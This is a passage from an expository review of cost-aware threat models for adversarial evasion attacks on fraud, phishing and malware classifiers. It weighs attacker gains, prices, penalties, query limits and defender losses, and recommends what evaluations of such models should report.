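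The penalty is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but a rough figure is often enough. With the check in place, the fraudster would expect to make $500 from the $10,000 application if there were no penalty. Any penalty above about $556 makes the application unprofitable.

### Gains, prices and possible changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues list eight practical considerations for attacks on tabular models: success rate, efficiency, transfer between models, feasibility, preserved meaning, plausibility, awareness of defences and suitable data. The list has no separate entry for the attacker's gain, the cost of a change or the penalty for getting caught.

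Research on machine-learning security has a similar gap. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that 27% never mentioned cost. In slides for a later talk, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) add that only three papers gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort. They describe a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues as perhaps the closest to their own. It also tried to relate adversarial examples to real-world threats, but they note that it mostly concerns computer vision.

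The attacker's gain determines which rows are worth attacking, and evading the model doesn't always secure that gain. Apruzzese (2022) points out that someone who lands on a phishing page hasn't yet handed anything over. Kireev and colleagues give each row its own gain, as do Sundaram and colleagues in their work on strategic classification. CAA, the constraint-aware attack used in TabularBench, doesn't account for gain, and neither do the cost-aware trees for Twitter spam.

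Feasibility rules determine which changes an attacker can make, and prices affect which of those changes the attacker prefers. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) argue that a realistic threat model needs attacks that are both physically possible and economically viable. Few methods meet both conditions. Kireev and colleagues set prices but treat features as independent, as do Allagan and colleagues in their phishing study. CAA enforces rules between features but has no prices. CaFA enforces rules that it finds in the data, but uses the number and size of the changes as a stand-in for prices.

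A realistic adversary model should also count the attacker's own work. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, so they were ranked by how few queries they had used. The winners, a team of two, needed 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-place contestant worked alone, needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-place team probably automated most of its 9,982 queries and may have put in the least effort.

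These dates are only a rough guide to effort, because nobody recorded working hours, and the winners submitted nothing before day 31 and had waited to see how others did. Even so, the number of queries is a poor measure of total cost. An attacker with free queries would sensibly make thousands of them to save a week of expert work.

### Costs paid once

Some costs don't depend on how many times the attacker uses the result. Suppose the fraudster in the loan example first has to spend $8,000 to find out which false details the model accepts. Without the income check, each application earns an expected $4,700 before that cost. A single application then loses $3,300 on average, but two make $1,400 in total. With 20 applications, the fixed cost is $400 each, and the average profit per application is $4,300.

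None of the attacks described in earlier sections includes this kind of cost. The defender could charge the full $8,000 to every application, but the attack would then look unprofitable even when an organised group could make money from it. Ignoring the $8,000 would make the attack look profitable for someone who would only use it once.

In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that building a tool that produces many attacks with nothing obvious in common is more expensive for a criminal than finding an adversarial example.

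A defender can raise an attacker's costs by making attacks harder to reuse. PhishLumos, a detector described in Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026), looks for phishing addresses that share infrastructure. In a test on 103 real campaigns with 6,020 addresses, it identified campaigns a median of eight days before experts confirmed them. It struggles when phishers use throwaway infrastructure, but they must then pay for new infrastructure more often, which makes each attempt more expensive even if the detector misses it.

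### Knowledge and queries

Kireev and colleagues let the attacker test any number of altered rows before using one. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how realistic such assumptions are (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Only 4.1% described systems that would give an outsider the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for attacks that don't require access to the model itself.

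They also compared the number of queries that outsiders can make with the number that published black-box evasion attacks need. About 19% of respondents didn't answer this question.

| Queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
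| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | not applicable |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because few systems set their query limit at the number most of these attacks need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, which adds 24.1% of respondents. Assuming that an attacker can make 1,000 queries is therefore realistic for at least a quarter of the systems in the survey.

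The figures may not describe banks well, because only 4.8% of respondents' companies were in finance or insurance. The survey also grouped a company's clients with its employees instead of with outsiders, so it may not capture what an ordinary bank customer can do.

One query to a lender's model might require a complete loan application. An attacker who can apply only once a month can't run a search that needs thousands of queries, unless they first build a copy of the model and test changes on it. Researchers have known how to include this limit since at least 2005, when Lowd and Meek counted queries.

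A defender can rely on a limit on queries if the system enforces it, but relying on attackers not knowing how the defence works is much riskier. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed with this distinction, which an anonymous reviewer of their paper drew. They also recommend stating exactly what the attacker knows about each part of the system, because researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. For example, only some white-box attackers know the training data.

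### How long an attack keeps working

The defender's response time limits how many attempts an attacker can spread a fixed cost over. A phishing page becomes useless once it is on a blocklist, and a false payslip loses its value once the lender recognises the template. In the loan example, the fraudster needs two applications to recover the $8,000. If the lender can block the method after the first, the fraudster's expected loss is $3,300, even without the income check.

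Berlin was willing to bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them on a large scale. He works for a company that sells this protection, and nobody tested the claim. Battista Biggio, a researcher in the same discussion, replied that it depends, because the changes these attacks make to a program are legitimate. He added that his own work aimed only to show that some detector designs are insecure, not to get past a complete commercial system. Both could be right, because an attack that fails on a large scale may still work against a few valuable targets.

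Most experiments ignore time by attacking a model that never changes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier work on practicality for this omission. Tong and colleagues repeatedly retrained their PDF malware detectors, but mainly to build a stronger defence before testing it. Allagan and colleagues based their prices on how long each change takes, which accounts for the attacker's delay but not the defender's response.

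### The defender's loss

The defender's loss can differ from the attacker's gain. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a commercial detector. The attacker gains the ransom if the victim pays, but the company that made the detector may lose almost nothing. If the victim refuses, the attacker gains nothing, but the victim still has to repair the damage.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when a robust model is worth its loss of accuracy. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes at the same rate on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile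 when

z < pA

If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the neural-network defences in earlier sections would exceed this limit.

The answer changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. If each successful attack costs k times as much, the same model gives

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

When k is 10, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio could be much higher for loans, because a fraudster may move the money to a country where the lender can't recover it. By contrast, some honest borrowers whom the lender approved by mistake will repay their loans.

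They conclude that most companies should first look for protection outside the model, such as the income check in the loan example. However, their formula treats the rate of attacks, p, as fixed. A defence that makes fraud unprofitable would reduce the number of attempts, and an easily fooled model could attract more. Their calculation should therefore use a different p for each model, based on what attackers would gain from it.

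### What should an evaluation report?

Nobody can include all of this in every experiment. A useful evaluation of a fraud or credit model could still report five things:

- The attacker's success rate at several budgets, chosen to fall on either side of real price jumps, such as the $20 card in the IEEE-CIS fraud data. The survival rates in the phishing study are a good way to show results for many budgets at once.
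- The attacker's total profit, including the cost of failed attempts, and not just the average per success.
- Accuracy and false alarms when there is no attack.
- The accuracy of a masked-feature baseline, which shows whether the defence is better than ignoring the features an attacker can change.
- Results with lower and higher costs, including any estimates of detection and penalties.

The last item shows which estimates deserve more work. In the loan example with the income check, the fraudster would expect to lose $800 even if the forged documents were free, so their price doesn't affect the decision. But if the check were less effective and 25% of applications succeeded, the expected profit would be $500 and the fraudster would apply. The lender should therefore measure how well the check works rather than research the price of forgeries.

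An evaluation should also report how many queries the attack used and roughly how long people spent preparing it. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the time it takes to write the attack's code, which they admit is an imperfect measure.

### The case for a simpler model

Lp norms make it much easier to compare studies. TabularBench could rank more than 200 models because every attacker had to stay within the same kind of limit. If each research group used its own prices, gains and penalties, a defence could look better in one paper than in another just because the simulated fraudster had a smaller budget.

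Every component also needs an estimate, and a defender can choose estimates that give a reassuring answer. If the lender in the example assumed a penalty of $20,000 instead of $2,000, the applicant would expect to lose $2,500 on the original application even without the income check, and the lender might decide that it had no fraud problem. A norm limit can be arbitrary too, but it is only one number, so readers can easily see when someone has changed it.

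Despite their criticism, Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate to test against attackers with perfect knowledge. Such tests show how bad an attack could get without relying on guesses about what today's criminals know. A reasonable compromise is to report one standard norm-based result for comparison with other studies, and a separate result that accounts for attack costs for decisions about a particular system.

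A defender choosing what to leave out of the second test should consider which way each omission shifts the result. Leaving out penalties or query limits makes the modeled attacker stronger, so the defender may give up some accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody would try. Leaving out the attacker's gain can hide a real threat. A lender that assumed every fraudster had a fixed budget of $300 would never test the $500 forgery, even though its expected profit is $4,700.
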